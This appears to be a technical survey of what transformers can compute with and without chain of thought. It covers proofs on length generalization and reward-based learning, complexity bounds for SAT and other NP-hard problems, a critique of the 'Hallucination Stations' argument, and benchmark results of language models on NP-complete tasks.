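For some types of move, exactly one move leads from any given value to any other, as with the rotations of a clock hand. For these moves, Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained on problems with one and two moves can solve problems with up to about d^c moves, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. For permutations, attention concentrates less strongly, and they prove only that the model can solve problems twice as long as those it trained on.

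They attribute the difference to irrelevant equations that happen to give the right answer. With five cups, 24 of the 120 permutations move a cup from one given place to another, so attending to the wrong equation gives the right answer one time in five. But this cannot fully explain the difference in their experiments, because they compared five cups with a clock of six positions, where a randomly chosen rotation is right one time in six. In the proof, the feedforward block's learned response to permutations also depends much more on the move than on the current value, whereas for clock rotations the two have about equal weight.

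Repeated self-training removes the limit for permutations. A model that can solve problems of one length writes solutions to problems twice as long, then trains on them. Nine doublings extend the length from two moves to 1,024. Huang and colleagues prove that this can continue up to the longest problems the vocabulary allows, without more correct solutions from outside. In their experiments, after several rounds of self-training, models did about as well with five cups as with the clock.

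The proof simplifies both the model and the task. Each equation takes up a single position, and the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular. Huang and colleagues limit the size of the outputs and train only two of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix. No variable appears twice in a chain, so longer problems need a larger vocabulary. The model's vectors grow with the vocabulary, so the theorem does not describe one fixed model on inputs of unlimited length. Huang and colleagues also measure the accuracy of each step when all the previous steps are correct.

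### Learning to write steps from rewards

Huang and colleagues' model starts with correct written steps, but Ran-Milo and colleagues study a model that has to discover the steps itself. They train it using reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the final answer, as is done for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

The task, described earlier, is to find the end of a directed path. The input lists the edges of two separate paths with n points each, in any order, and then gives a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either path. It gets a reward of 1 if that point is the end of the path it started on, and 0 otherwise.

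One layer can express a solution that follows the path at every step. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that whether training finds this solution depends on the starting points in the training data. If a share c of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to take the right step with probability at least 1 − ε. This takes time at most proportional to n²/(cε²). The model then takes the right step from any starting point, even one farther from the end than any in its training data.

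If every example starts farther from the end than some fixed fraction of n, training barely changes the model, even after time exponential in n. At first, the model takes some steps at random and may jump to a distant point or to the other path. After such a jump, it is equally likely to reach either end, so the reward is unrelated to whether its other steps were right.

If the chance of a jump is 10 percent at each step, the model completes 10 steps without a jump about 35 percent of the time, but 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. Training therefore often gets useful feedback from short paths but almost never from long ones. This is a proved case in which a model can express a solution that training does not find in any reasonable time.

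The proof uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. It also assumes that

- the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward along a path and a fixed minimum probability of switching paths;
- the model treats all points alike at the start, writes only points and never writes the same one twice in a row;
- training changes only the attention matrix and follows the exact average gradient continuously, instead of estimating it from samples.

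The positive result also assumes that no training examples start at intermediate distances. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this assumption is needed only for their proof, and they found the same overall pattern in small models without most of these simplifications.

They also tested language models on systems of arithmetic equations, where the model has to find the value of one variable. They trained two models. The first was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model with 3 billion parameters, and the second had already learned from written solutions to easier problems of the same kind. The table gives their accuracy on the hardest problems, which had complexity 15 for the first model and 20 for the second.

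| Starting model | Complexity of training problems | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Only 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Trained on easier solutions | Only 20 | 43.15% |
| Trained on easier solutions | 1 to 17 | 78.68% |
| Trained on easier solutions | 1 to 20 | 84.77% |

Training on a mixture that left out the hardest problems worked much better than training on the hardest problems alone. Training on very simple problems alone was not enough either, so the models needed a range of difficulty.

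Ran-Milo and colleagues also examined 100 correct solutions by the trained Qwen model to problems in which the relevant variables formed a single chain. In 98 of them, the model traced the chain back from the target variable and then calculated the values forward. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so it did not require this method.

### What failures and successes can establish

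A model's failure to learn a task does not prove that no suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues chose repeated squaring because cryptographers conjecture that, under certain conditions, no parallel method is much faster than calculating one square after another. They acknowledge that their version does not exactly meet these conditions. It does have a shortcut.

All the numbers in their version are below 1,000, so the squares eventually repeat. Modulo 11, for example, repeatedly squaring 3 gives 3, 9, 4, 5, 3, 9 and so on. A threshold circuit can count the squarings, find the place in the cycle and look up the answer in a fixed table. This version is therefore in TC0, so the TC0 bound cannot explain why models had difficulty learning it without written steps. The models may have had too few layers for the shortcut, or training may have failed to find it.

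Success on inputs of limited length does not disprove a bound either. Transformers with constant precision cannot compute PARITY on inputs of every length, yet Li and colleagues trained models with 16-bit precision that learned addition modulo 2, which is the same problem. Li and colleagues explain that the inputs were too short for the limit to matter. The standard 16-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2,048, so it is precise enough for exact counting on shorter inputs.

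The same caution applies to permutations. Composing 1,024 permutations in pairs takes ten rounds. If each round takes two layers, a 20-layer model could compose them all in one forward pass, even if TC0 differs from NC1.

A more informative test is whether the number of layers a model needs grows with input length. For example, Xu and Sato's results for looped transformers on permutations matched the number of rounds needed to combine the permutations in pairs. Such results support the theory over the lengths tested, but they cannot rule out a shallower solution that training did not find.

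## What the bounds imply for NP-hard problems

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Satisfiability (SAT) is NP-hard, as are many problems in scheduling, routing and planning. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP, so SAT can represent the rest. A SAT formula here is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins variables or negated variables with OR. In 3-SAT, every clause has three variables or negated variables. Below, n is the number of variables in the formula.

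### What solving every instance would require

| What the model may do | It solves every SAT instance only if |
|---|---|
| One forward pass with log precision | TC0 = NP |
| Polynomially many tokens, with one set of weights for all lengths | P = NP |
| Polynomially many sampled tokens, with a small chance of error | NP ⊆ BPP |
| Polynomially many tokens, with unrestricted position encodings for each length | NP ⊆ P/poly |
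| Exponentially many tokens | No condition |

A fixed-depth transformer could solve SAT without chain of thought only if TC0 = NP, because SAT is NP-complete. With polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, so solving SAT this way would require P = NP. Conversely, if P equaled NP, some transformer with idealized attention could solve SAT with a polynomial-length chain, though the polynomial might be far too large to be useful.

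BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with error probability at most one third on every input. Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that BPP lies inside P/poly, so NP ⊆ BPP would imply NP ⊆ P/poly.

The Karp–Lipton theorem shows that if NP ⊆ P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The proof starts with questions of the form "for every x, is there a y that makes φ(x, y) true?" If SAT has polynomial-size circuits, a small circuit can also find a suitable y by fixing one variable at a time and testing whether the rest is still satisfiable. The question then becomes "is there a small circuit that outputs a suitable y for every x?", which swaps the order of "for every" and "there is". Repeating the swap reduces any longer series of alternating quantifiers to two.

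Exponentially many tokens are enough because a model can try all 2^n assignments. Le and colleagues state that transformers can simulate Turing machines for every time bound r(n) that is at least the input length, including exponential bounds. For an exponential bound such as 2^n, the numbers in the model need O(log r(n)) bits, which grows in proportion to n instead of log n.

P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-length chains of thought for NP-hard problems, but not chains of about n^(log n) tokens. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, implies that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some constant δ > 0. A Turing machine can simulate t tokens in roughly t² steps, so under this hypothesis a chain for 3-SAT needs exponentially many tokens, about 2^(δn/2).

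### Checking a solution and finding one

Consider the formula

(x1 OR NOT x2) AND (x2 OR x3) AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x3).

The assignment x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 makes every clause true, but x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 fails because it makes both parts of the last clause false. To check an assignment, a circuit only needs to look up each variable's value, take an OR within each clause and take an AND over all clauses. This circuit has the same depth for any number of clauses and needs no threshold gates, so checking is in AC0.

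A transformer can use the same stages. One layer retrieves the proposed values, another determines whether each clause contains a true literal, and a third checks whether any clause has none.

Checking is this easy because the formula is a flat list of clauses. Evaluating an arbitrarily nested formula is NC1-complete, but the standard reduction from circuits to clauses gives every gate its own variable. A proposed solution therefore includes every gate's value, and a shallow circuit can check these values in parallel.

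The difficulty of SAT therefore lies in finding a satisfying assignment. Deciding whether one exists is hardly easier, since a program that decides satisfiability can construct an assignment with one call per variable. A "no" is also harder to check than a "yes". No known method gives every unsatisfiable formula a proof of polynomial length, so if a model answers "no" because its search failed, confirming that answer may require repeating the search.

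#### Sampling many answers

Checking an assignment takes little computation, so a model can sample many and keep any that works. Only one sample has to be right, whereas a majority vote needs the right answer to be the most common. If each sample is independently right with probability p, at least one of k samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1 percent, this is about 63 percent with 100 samples and 99 percent with 459.

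Sampling is less useful when the model's guesses are no better than random. If a formula has only one solution, a random assignment has about a one in a million chance of being right with 20 variables, and less than one in 10^15 with 50. Drawing a polynomial number of samples, each with a chain of polynomial length, is still a randomized polynomial-time algorithm, so sampling can't solve every instance of an NP-hard problem unless NP ⊆ BPP.

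Xu and Sato use sampled chains of thought to estimate how many solutions a formula has. This works for formulas such as (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), which are easy to satisfy. For a list of clauses that must all be true, an estimate with a guaranteed percentage error would be zero exactly when no solution exists, so computing it would decide SAT.

### Routes to a particular instance

The theorems concern a single method that works for all instances, so they do not rule out a correct answer on any individual formula. For example, a program that always answers "yes" is right about every satisfiable formula. How much a model's success tells us depends on how it reached the answer, and different methods would produce different patterns of success and failure.

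| Route | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The instance is small | Accuracy falls as the number of variables grows, even if the structure stays the same |
| The instance belongs to an easy family | Structure matters more than size, and a few added clauses can cause failure |
| A long chain searches | On hard formulas, the tokens needed grow exponentially, and a smaller budget lowers accuracy |
| An approximate answer is enough | Solutions are good but often not optimal |
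| Surface statistics give the answer away | The model answers yes or no correctly without being able to produce a solution |
| The model recalls a stored solution | Accuracy falls when the variables have new names or the clauses a new order |
| An external solver does the work | Accuracy depends on translating the problem correctly and falls without the solver |

A model may combine several routes, for example by guessing part of an assignment from surface statistics and then searching for the rest.

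### Small instances and stored solutions

With enough blank tokens, one forward pass can try every assignment in parallel. A formula with 10 variables and 42 clauses has 1,024 assignments, so about 43,000 blank tokens are enough to give each assignment-clause pair its own position. Each position checks whether its assignment satisfies its clause, and attention then combines the results. The number of layers does not depend on n, but a formula with 20 variables and 85 clauses would need about 89 million blank tokens.

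Digulescu argues in *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* that practical applications only need algorithms that work up to some maximum size. Such an algorithm may differ from the best general one and may use a "hint" that depends only on the input's size. If the hint has polynomial length and the algorithm takes polynomial time at every size, the problem is in P/poly.

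Trained weights could contain such a hint for inputs up to a model's maximum length. But Digulescu notes that finding the hint may take exponential time and that there may be no practical way to check whether a proposed hint is adequate. So even if suitable weights exist for small instances, training may not find them.

Memorized solutions cover very few instances. For 20 variables, there are 9,120 possible clauses with three different variables, and more than 10^200 ways to choose 85 of them. Recall can therefore explain success on a well-known puzzle or a published test set, but not on newly generated random formulas. Renaming the variables is a useful test for recall because it does not change how hard a formula is for a general algorithm.

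### Easy families and typical instances

#### Formulas with two variables per clause

In 2-SAT, every clause has two parts and is equivalent to a pair of rules. The clause (NOT x OR y), for example, means "if x, then y" and "if not y, then not x". A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable x, these rules lead from x to NOT x and from NOT x back to x. 2-SAT is therefore a directed connectivity problem, which an ordinary computer can solve in linear time. A transformer with a polynomial-length chain of thought can therefore solve every 2-SAT formula, as can a padded transformer with log n loops.

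#### Horn formulas

Horn formulas consist of rules, facts and prohibited combinations. A model can write one token for each variable it proves true. At each step, it finds a rule whose conditions are all in the chain of thought and whose conclusion is not. This takes at most n steps for n variables. The model then checks whether the chain contains a prohibited combination. Although Horn satisfiability is P-complete, a formula with 1,000 variables needs only about 1,000 tokens.

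#### Few constraints

If every clause has exactly three different variables and no variable appears in more than three clauses, the formula always has a solution. Any k clauses contain 3k places for variables, and one variable can fill at most three of them, so the clauses contain at least k different variables. By Hall's marriage theorem, we can therefore assign each clause its own variable and set that variable to make the clause true. Craig Tovey proved this in 1984 and also showed that the problem becomes NP-complete if variables may appear up to four times. A formula from a trivial family can therefore look almost the same as one from a hard family.

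#### A small set of key variables

Some formulas become easy once a few variables have values. Researchers call such a set of variables a backdoor. For example, (a OR b OR NOT c) is not a Horn clause, because two of its variables are unnegated. Setting a = 1 satisfies the clause, and setting a = 0 leaves (b OR NOT c), which is the rule "if c, then b".

With k such variables, a model can try all 2^k combinations and solve an easy formula for each. For 1,000 variables and a Horn backdoor of five, this takes at most about 32 × 1,000 = 32,000 tokens. A backdoor of ten takes about a million, and one of 20 about a billion. This is an example of parameterized complexity, which measures difficulty by some feature of the instance as well as its length. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input length, so the exponential part depends only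 on the parameter k.

The calculation assumes the model knows which variables to set. There are more than 8 trillion ways to choose five variables out of 1,000, so testing every set would take far more computation than using the right one. Good heuristics for choosing variables can avoid most of this work.

#### Random and typical formulas

Worst-case hardness also gives little information about typical instances. In random 3-SAT, a generator picks clauses independently, and the ratio of clauses to variables largely determines the difficulty. When there are many variables, almost all formulas are satisfiable below about 4.27 clauses per variable and unsatisfiable above it.

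Each assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n(7/8)^m solutions on average. For 50 variables, the average is about 2.25 million with 150 clauses and about 500 with 213. Simple local search usually finds a solution quickly when a formula is well below the threshold. The hardest random formulas for most algorithms are close to the threshold, where solutions are rare but contradictions are not yet easy to find.

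A problem's complexity class also poorly predicts how much language models write when working on it. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models twelve algorithmic tasks on lists of 10 to 100 items, without external tools. They ranked the tasks by average output length and by worst-case running time. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.008 and 0.213 for all five models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

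With 80 items, one Nemotron model needed more tokens to reach 50 percent accuracy on sorting than on subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. Wu and colleagues explain that sorting requires a long output in which errors can spread, while subset sum often allows local reasoning.

Eighty numbers have about 10^24 subsets, far more than a model can try in the 16,000 tokens Wu and colleagues allowed. But many of these subsets may be solutions. For example, if every number is below 100, the subsets have fewer than 8,000 different sums, so a typical target near the middle has an enormous number of solutions. A model can therefore succeed on such lists even if the worst case takes exponential time.

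### Searching with a long chain

Uwe Schöning's algorithm for 3-SAT, published in 1999, shows how much a simple search can improve on trying every assignment. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random value for every variable.
2. If some clause is false, pick one of its three variables at random and flip its value.
3. Repeat the previous step until every clause is true or the algorithm has made 3n flips. If it has not found a solution by then, start again with new random values.

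Suppose the formula has a solution. In any false clause, at least one of the three variables must differ from that solution, or the clause would be true. Flipping one of the three at random therefore brings the assignment closer to the solution with probability at least 1/3 and otherwise moves it farther away.

If the assignment starts with j wrong values, the standard formula for a random walk gives a probability of about (1/2)^j that it ever reaches the solution. A random starting value is wrong with probability 1/2, so on average each variable contributes a factor of

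1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4.

One attempt thus succeeds with probability about (3/4)^n, and the search needs about (4/3)^n restarts. Stopping after 3n flips changes these figures by at most a polynomial factor, which the table leaves out.

| Variables | Possible assignments | Restarts | Flips, at 3n per restart | Time at 100 flips per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 18 | 533 | 5 seconds |
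| 20 | About 1 million | 315 | 19,000 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 5,600 | 504,000 | 84 minutes |
| 50 | About 10^15 | 1.8 million | 265 million | 31 days |
| 100 | About 10^30 | 3 trillion | 9 × 10^14 | About 300,000 years |

In principle, a model can write one token per flip, because a forward pass needs only constant depth to look up the latest value of each variable and find a false clause. At that rate, a million tokens are enough for 32 variables. The limit falls to 25 variables if the model uses ten tokens to describe each flip and to 18 if it uses 100, so having ten times as many tokens adds only about seven variables.

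The restarts are independent, so a model can also run them as separate samples. For 50 variables, 1.8 million chains of 150 flips each do the same work as one chain of 265 million flips. However, many short chains can't replace one long chain when the task is to follow a long path through a graph.

These figures describe the average work for a satisfiable formula with few solutions. A formula with many solutions usually takes much less. If a formula has no solution, the search cannot prove it, and each failed attempt only makes a solution somewhat less likely. Faster algorithms exist, but they still take exponential time. The best known randomized algorithms for 3-SAT take about 1.307^n steps, compared with about 1.333^n for Schöning's.

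### Why practical solvers do better

According to Digulescu, modern SAT solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables. Most use conflict-driven clause learning, which draws conclusions from each failed attempt and uses them in later ones.

Suppose a formula contains the clauses (NOT a OR b), (NOT b OR c) and (NOT b OR NOT c), among many others. If the solver sets a = 1, the first clause forces b = 1. The other two then require c to be both 1 and 0. The solver traces this contradiction back to b alone and adds the new clause (NOT b), which rules out half of all assignments. This clause holds whatever values the other variables take, so the solver never sets b = 1 again. It then returns to the decision that caused the conflict and continues.

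Formulas from applications often suit this method. When engineers check a circuit design, most variables represent gates whose values follow from the circuit's inputs, so there are far fewer real choices than variables. Solvers also concentrate on variables from recent conflicts, which can lead them to a small set of key variables without an explicit search for one.

These solvers are still slow on some inputs. A standard hard example is a formula that encodes the impossible task of placing m + 1 pigeons in m holes with at most one pigeon per hole. Basic conflict-driven clause learning relies on a rule called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any resolution proof that these formulas are unsatisfiable has exponential length. But anyone who recognizes the puzzle can solve it by counting the pigeons and holes. A language model that recognizes the pattern could therefore answer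 a formula on which a basic solver fails, without having a better general algorithm.

### Approximate answers and surface statistics

In many practical tasks, a good solution is enough, even if it isn't perfect. If each clause of a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so a model can reach that level without reading the formula. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied.

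Other problems differ in how well algorithms can approximate them. The knapsack problem asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, and a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the best value. The traveling salesperson problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. If distances are arbitrary, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest length, unless P equals NP. If distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct way, a classical algorithm finds routes at most 1.5 times the minimum length. A score close to the optimum therefore means something different for each problem.

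Surface statistics matter most when a test only requires deciding whether a solution exists. Suppose every formula in a test has 50 variables, and half the formulas have 150 random clauses while the other half have 300. Nearly all the shorter formulas are satisfiable, while fewer than one in 200 of the longer ones are. A model can get almost every answer right by counting clauses, which one forward pass can do. A test can prevent this by using satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas with the same number of clauses, or by requiring the model to produce a satisfying assignment.

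### Using an external solver

A model with access to a solver needs only to translate the problem into clauses and interpret the result. For a circuit, the translation adds a few clauses per gate, so its length grows in proportion to the circuit's size. The solver does any exponential work, and it runs much faster than a language model can write. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that language models took 10,000 to 350,000 times as long as ordinary programs on formal-language tasks.

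At a ratio of 10,000, a search that takes a model 31 days would take a program less than five minutes. This speedup makes larger instances solvable but doesn't change how the running time grows. For Schöning's algorithm, it adds about 30 variables to the largest instance solvable in a given time.

External memory also removes a limit that applies to a fixed model on very long inputs. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a standard transformer with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. Each additional 1 changes the value of 1 + 1 + ... + 1, but once the expression is long enough, rounding makes the model treat some of these sums alike.

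Qiao and colleagues show that, even with unlimited precision, changing one of N input tokens changes the output of an L-layer model by at most a constant times ln^(L−1)(N)/N. This bound approaches zero as N grows, so the model can't keep a fixed margin of confidence on problems where one token can change the answer. SAT is such a problem, because negating one variable can make a formula unsatisfiable. The result does not contradict the simulations of Turing machines, which use hard attention or let precision or other parts of the model grow.

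Qiao and colleagues then consider an agent that calls transformers repeatedly and has an external memory and simple tools. They prove that for every Turing machine, some agent of this type with fixed-precision transformers computes the same function. Each call handles a small part of the computation, while the memory holds the rest. Such an agent can solve SAT by brute force, but the theorem does not reduce the number of steps this takes.

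### The argument from the cost of one token

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from complexity theory. It argues that a language model takes about N²d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of its vectors, and so can't correctly carry out any task that needs more. Its theorem states that a model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N.

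The core of the argument is sound for a single forward pass. The time hierarchy theorem, which the paper cites, guarantees that some problems solvable in cubic time cannot be solved in about quadratic time. No forward pass can solve those problems, and this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

However, the formula counts the operations in one pass, while a model generates its answer over many passes. On a programming forum, the user hwayne compared the argument to claiming that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a constant amount of work per clock cycle. The step-counting results support this objection. If a problem takes n³ steps on a Turing machine, some transformer can solve it with about n³ tokens. Le and colleagues use the same time hierarchy theorem to prove that longer chains solve strictly more problems, even with the same number of layers per token.

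#### The examples

In their examples, Sikka and Sikka also treat the time one method takes as the minimum time the task requires. One example is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n. Writing out all n^k strings does take exponentially long, but the model also generates exponentially many tokens. They extend the claim to finding how many such strings there are, which doesn't require listing them because the answer is n^k.

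Another example is multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual n³ method. A prompt that lists both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴. This is more than n³, so the example falls within Sikka and Sikka's own limit. Matrix multiplication is also in TC0, because a threshold circuit can compute all the products in parallel and then add them.

For the traveling salesperson problem, they consider checking whether a proposed route is the shortest, and count about 10^17 possible routes for 20 cities. They explicitly exclude heuristics and precomputed bounds, but an exact method can avoid most of this work without either. Dynamic programming, which stores the shortest way to visit each subset of the cities, needs about n²2^n operations, or roughly 420 million for 20 cities.

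#### Checking another agent's work

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent can't in general verify another's solution, because checking would take at least as long as solving. hwayne points out that they confuse the time needed to solve a problem with the time needed to check a solution. SAT may take exponential time to solve, but a constant-depth circuit can check a proposed assignment.

Checking a matrix product also takes less work than computing it. To check whether C is the product of A and B, Rūsiņš Freivalds's method compares A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r of zeros and ones. This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. Twenty repetitions reduce that probability to less than one in a million.

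The traveling salesperson example is harder to dismiss because it concerns whether a route is the shortest possible. Confirming this requires showing that no shorter route exists, and no one knows a polynomial-time method for that. But checking that a route is shorter than a given limit takes only one addition per city. An agent can therefore reliably check some claims about a hard problem and not others.

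#### Reasoning tokens

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. They argue that the model can still do only the same bounded amount of computation at each reasoning step, and that a step may require more. But an algorithm can divide its work into steps of any size. A Turing machine only applies a fixed table of rules at each step, which a single forward pass can do. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) likewise rejects the unqualified claim that a chain of thought leaves a model's computational class unchanged.

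They also argue that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This is correct for large enough instances, but the limit comes from the budget rather than the model. At one token per flip, Schöning's search fits into a million tokens for 30 variables but needs more than 200 million for 50.

In support, they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models fail on harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move n disks from one peg to another, and the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The difficulty is the length of the answer, since a simple rule determines each move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) estimates the number of intermediate tokens a task needs from the number of steps on a Turing machine. By this estimate, the number of tokens for the Tower of Hanoi grows in proportion to the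 output. For ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, tens of thousands of tokens would be enough in principle. For 20 disks, the answer alone has more than a million moves.

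## How language models perform on NP-hard instances

Some tests of language models on NP-hard problems require the model to solve each instance itself, for example by deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. Others require it to write a program, which a computer then runs on the instances. A short program can carry out an exponential search, so a model may write a correct one and still be unable to solve the same instances in its chain of thought. A model may also solve a small instance step by step but make mistakes when writing a program.

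### Programs for easy and hard versions of a problem

P2NPCBench, a benchmark published in October by Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, pairs twelve NP-complete problems with similar problems in P. For example, it pairs 3-SAT with 2-SAT, and coloring a graph with three colors with coloring it with two. The model writes one Python program for each problem statement. The program passes only if it gives an acceptable answer in every test case within the time limit.

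All twelve models did better on the problems in P than on the NP-complete ones, with average pass rates of 63.8 percent and 35.4 percent. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Pass rate, problems in P | Pass rate, NP-complete problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.3% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% | 39.3% |
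| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.5% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.4% | 7.3% |

Faulty programs caused more of the failed test cases for NP-complete problems than slow ones did, even though a correct program for such a problem can simply try every possibility. Crashes made up 44.1 percent of the failures, wrong answers 33.2 percent, and timeouts 22.7 percent. Nearly half of the crashes were due to malformed or truncated code. These figures give extra weight to programs that cannot run, because such a program fails all its test cases.

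Sayeedi and colleagues also point out that raising the time limit from 1 to 10 seconds increased the average pass rate for NP-complete problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 percent. This is weaker evidence, because a program that takes 2^n steps can handle only about three more variables in ten times the time. The paper's main text also does not explain why both figures are below the overall average of 35.4 percent.

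The gap between the two versions of a problem varies widely:

| Problem in P | NP-complete problem | Average pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs that all visit two machines in the same order | Scheduling jobs with different orders of machines | 73.6% and 28.6% |
| Exact cover by sets of two | Exact cover by sets of three | 62.2% and 21.0% |
| 2-SAT | 3-SAT | 70.8% and 45.5% |
| Matching in pairs | Matching in triples | 69.6% and 64.4% |
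| Coloring the edges of a bipartite graph | Coloring the edges of a cubic graph | 26.7% and 24.2% |

A problem's complexity class gives only a rough idea of how hard it is to program a solution. Edge coloring of bipartite graphs is in P, but the algorithm is complicated, and most models could not program it. By contrast, an exhaustive search for 3-SAT is short and appears in many textbooks. Gemma 3 27B scored highest on 3-SAT, at 78.7 percent, although it did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

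#### The effect of wording

The problem statements in P2NPCBench avoid textbook language. A language model rewrote each problem for up to ten rounds, trying to make four other models fail, while automatic checks tested whether the answer stayed the same. Between the original and final versions, the average pass rate of the twelve tested models fell from 86.0 to 56.4 percent for problems in P and from 61.4 to 41.9 percent for NP-complete problems.

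Rewording easy problems lowered the pass rate by 29.6 points, more than the original 24.6-point difference between easy and hard problems. For 2-SAT alone, the pass rate fell from 94.0 to 45.4 percent. This suggests that recall explains part of the models' success on familiar problems. But the rewording also made the problem statements long, averaging 378 words, and sometimes changed their meaning. Reviewers found and removed 20 unfaithful statements in a sample of 480, so some probably remain among those they did not check.

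Earlier benchmarks varied either the complexity class or the wording. NPHardEval (2024) covers problems in P as well as NP-complete and NP-hard ones, but gives each task a single wording. EHOP (2025) presents three NP-hard problems both in textbook form and as everyday stories, and models did better with the textbook form.

P2NPCBench gives little information about how well models search in a chain of thought, because any search happens when the program runs. Testing this ability requires instances that the model has to solve itself.

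### Formulas that are hard for solvers

A model could fail on random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold because the search is difficult, or because the number of clauses no longer indicates whether the formula is satisfiable. To separate these causes, *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) uses two families of unsatisfiable formulas with at most three variables per clause and almost the same ratio of clauses to variables, about 2.67 for the harder family.

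The formulas describe parity constraints on a graph. Each edge has a bit, and a constraint at each point fixes whether the sum of the bits on its edges must be odd or even. In a triangle with bits a, b and c, for example, suppose a + b must be odd, while b + c and a + c must be even. The three sums must then add up to an odd number. But that total counts every bit twice, so it is always even, and no values can satisfy all three constraints.

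A solver can find the contradiction more easily on some graphs than on others. A ladder, which is two parallel paths joined by rungs, has short resolution proofs. On an expander, a graph whose parts are all well connected to one another, every resolution proof has exponential length. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose encountered a median of 5,550 conflicts, or contradictions, on expanders and 117 on ladders.

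Verma then gave three language models smaller formulas, with 12 to 30 variables, and asked only whether each was satisfiable. The table shows their accuracy in July 2026, along with Glucose's median number of conflicts at about 24 variables.

| Formulas | Satisfiable? | Conflicts | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 3 clauses per variable | Yes | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
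| Random, 6 clauses per variable | No | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Parity on a ladder | No | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Parity on an expander | No | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral did better on ladders than on expanders, as would be expected if the models had the same difficulties as the solver, but Llama 4 did much worse on ladders. The average difference was only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The random unsatisfiable formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose but among the hardest for the models.

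Whether a formula was satisfiable mattered more. Llama 4 was right about every satisfiable random formula and wrong about every unsatisfiable one, the same result as always answering "satisfiable". Mistral is harder to assess because it gave no usable answer for 58 percent of the satisfiable formulas.

The way the formula was written also mattered. Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in five pigeonhole formulas, which does not change how long a resolution proof has to be. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100 to 6.7 percent, as one would expect if it had recognized the originals, while Llama 4's rose from 0 to 6.7 percent. In a separate test, Llama 3.3 mislabeled as unsatisfiable 18.8 percent of satisfiable formulas that looked like pigeonhole problems, compared with 2.1 percent of similar random ones. These results suggest that Llama 3.3, at least, relied on surface cues rather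 than search, though five formulas are a small sample.

The comparison between ladders and expanders is less decisive than the solver's results suggest. At 12 to 24 variables, Glucose's median number of conflicts was only about 3.5 times as high for expanders as for ladders, and the gap grew much larger only on formulas bigger than those given to the models. Parity constraints are also linear equations modulo 2, so an algorithm that does not rely on resolution can solve both families in polynomial time. A model that used such an algorithm need not do much worse on expanders.

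#### Tokens and solver effort

A model that searched like a solver would also write more tokens when the solver needed more conflicts. Verma tested this with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter reasoning model. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its median output was 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, excluding answers that reached the limit. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it wrote more on expanders, but that difference could be due to chance.

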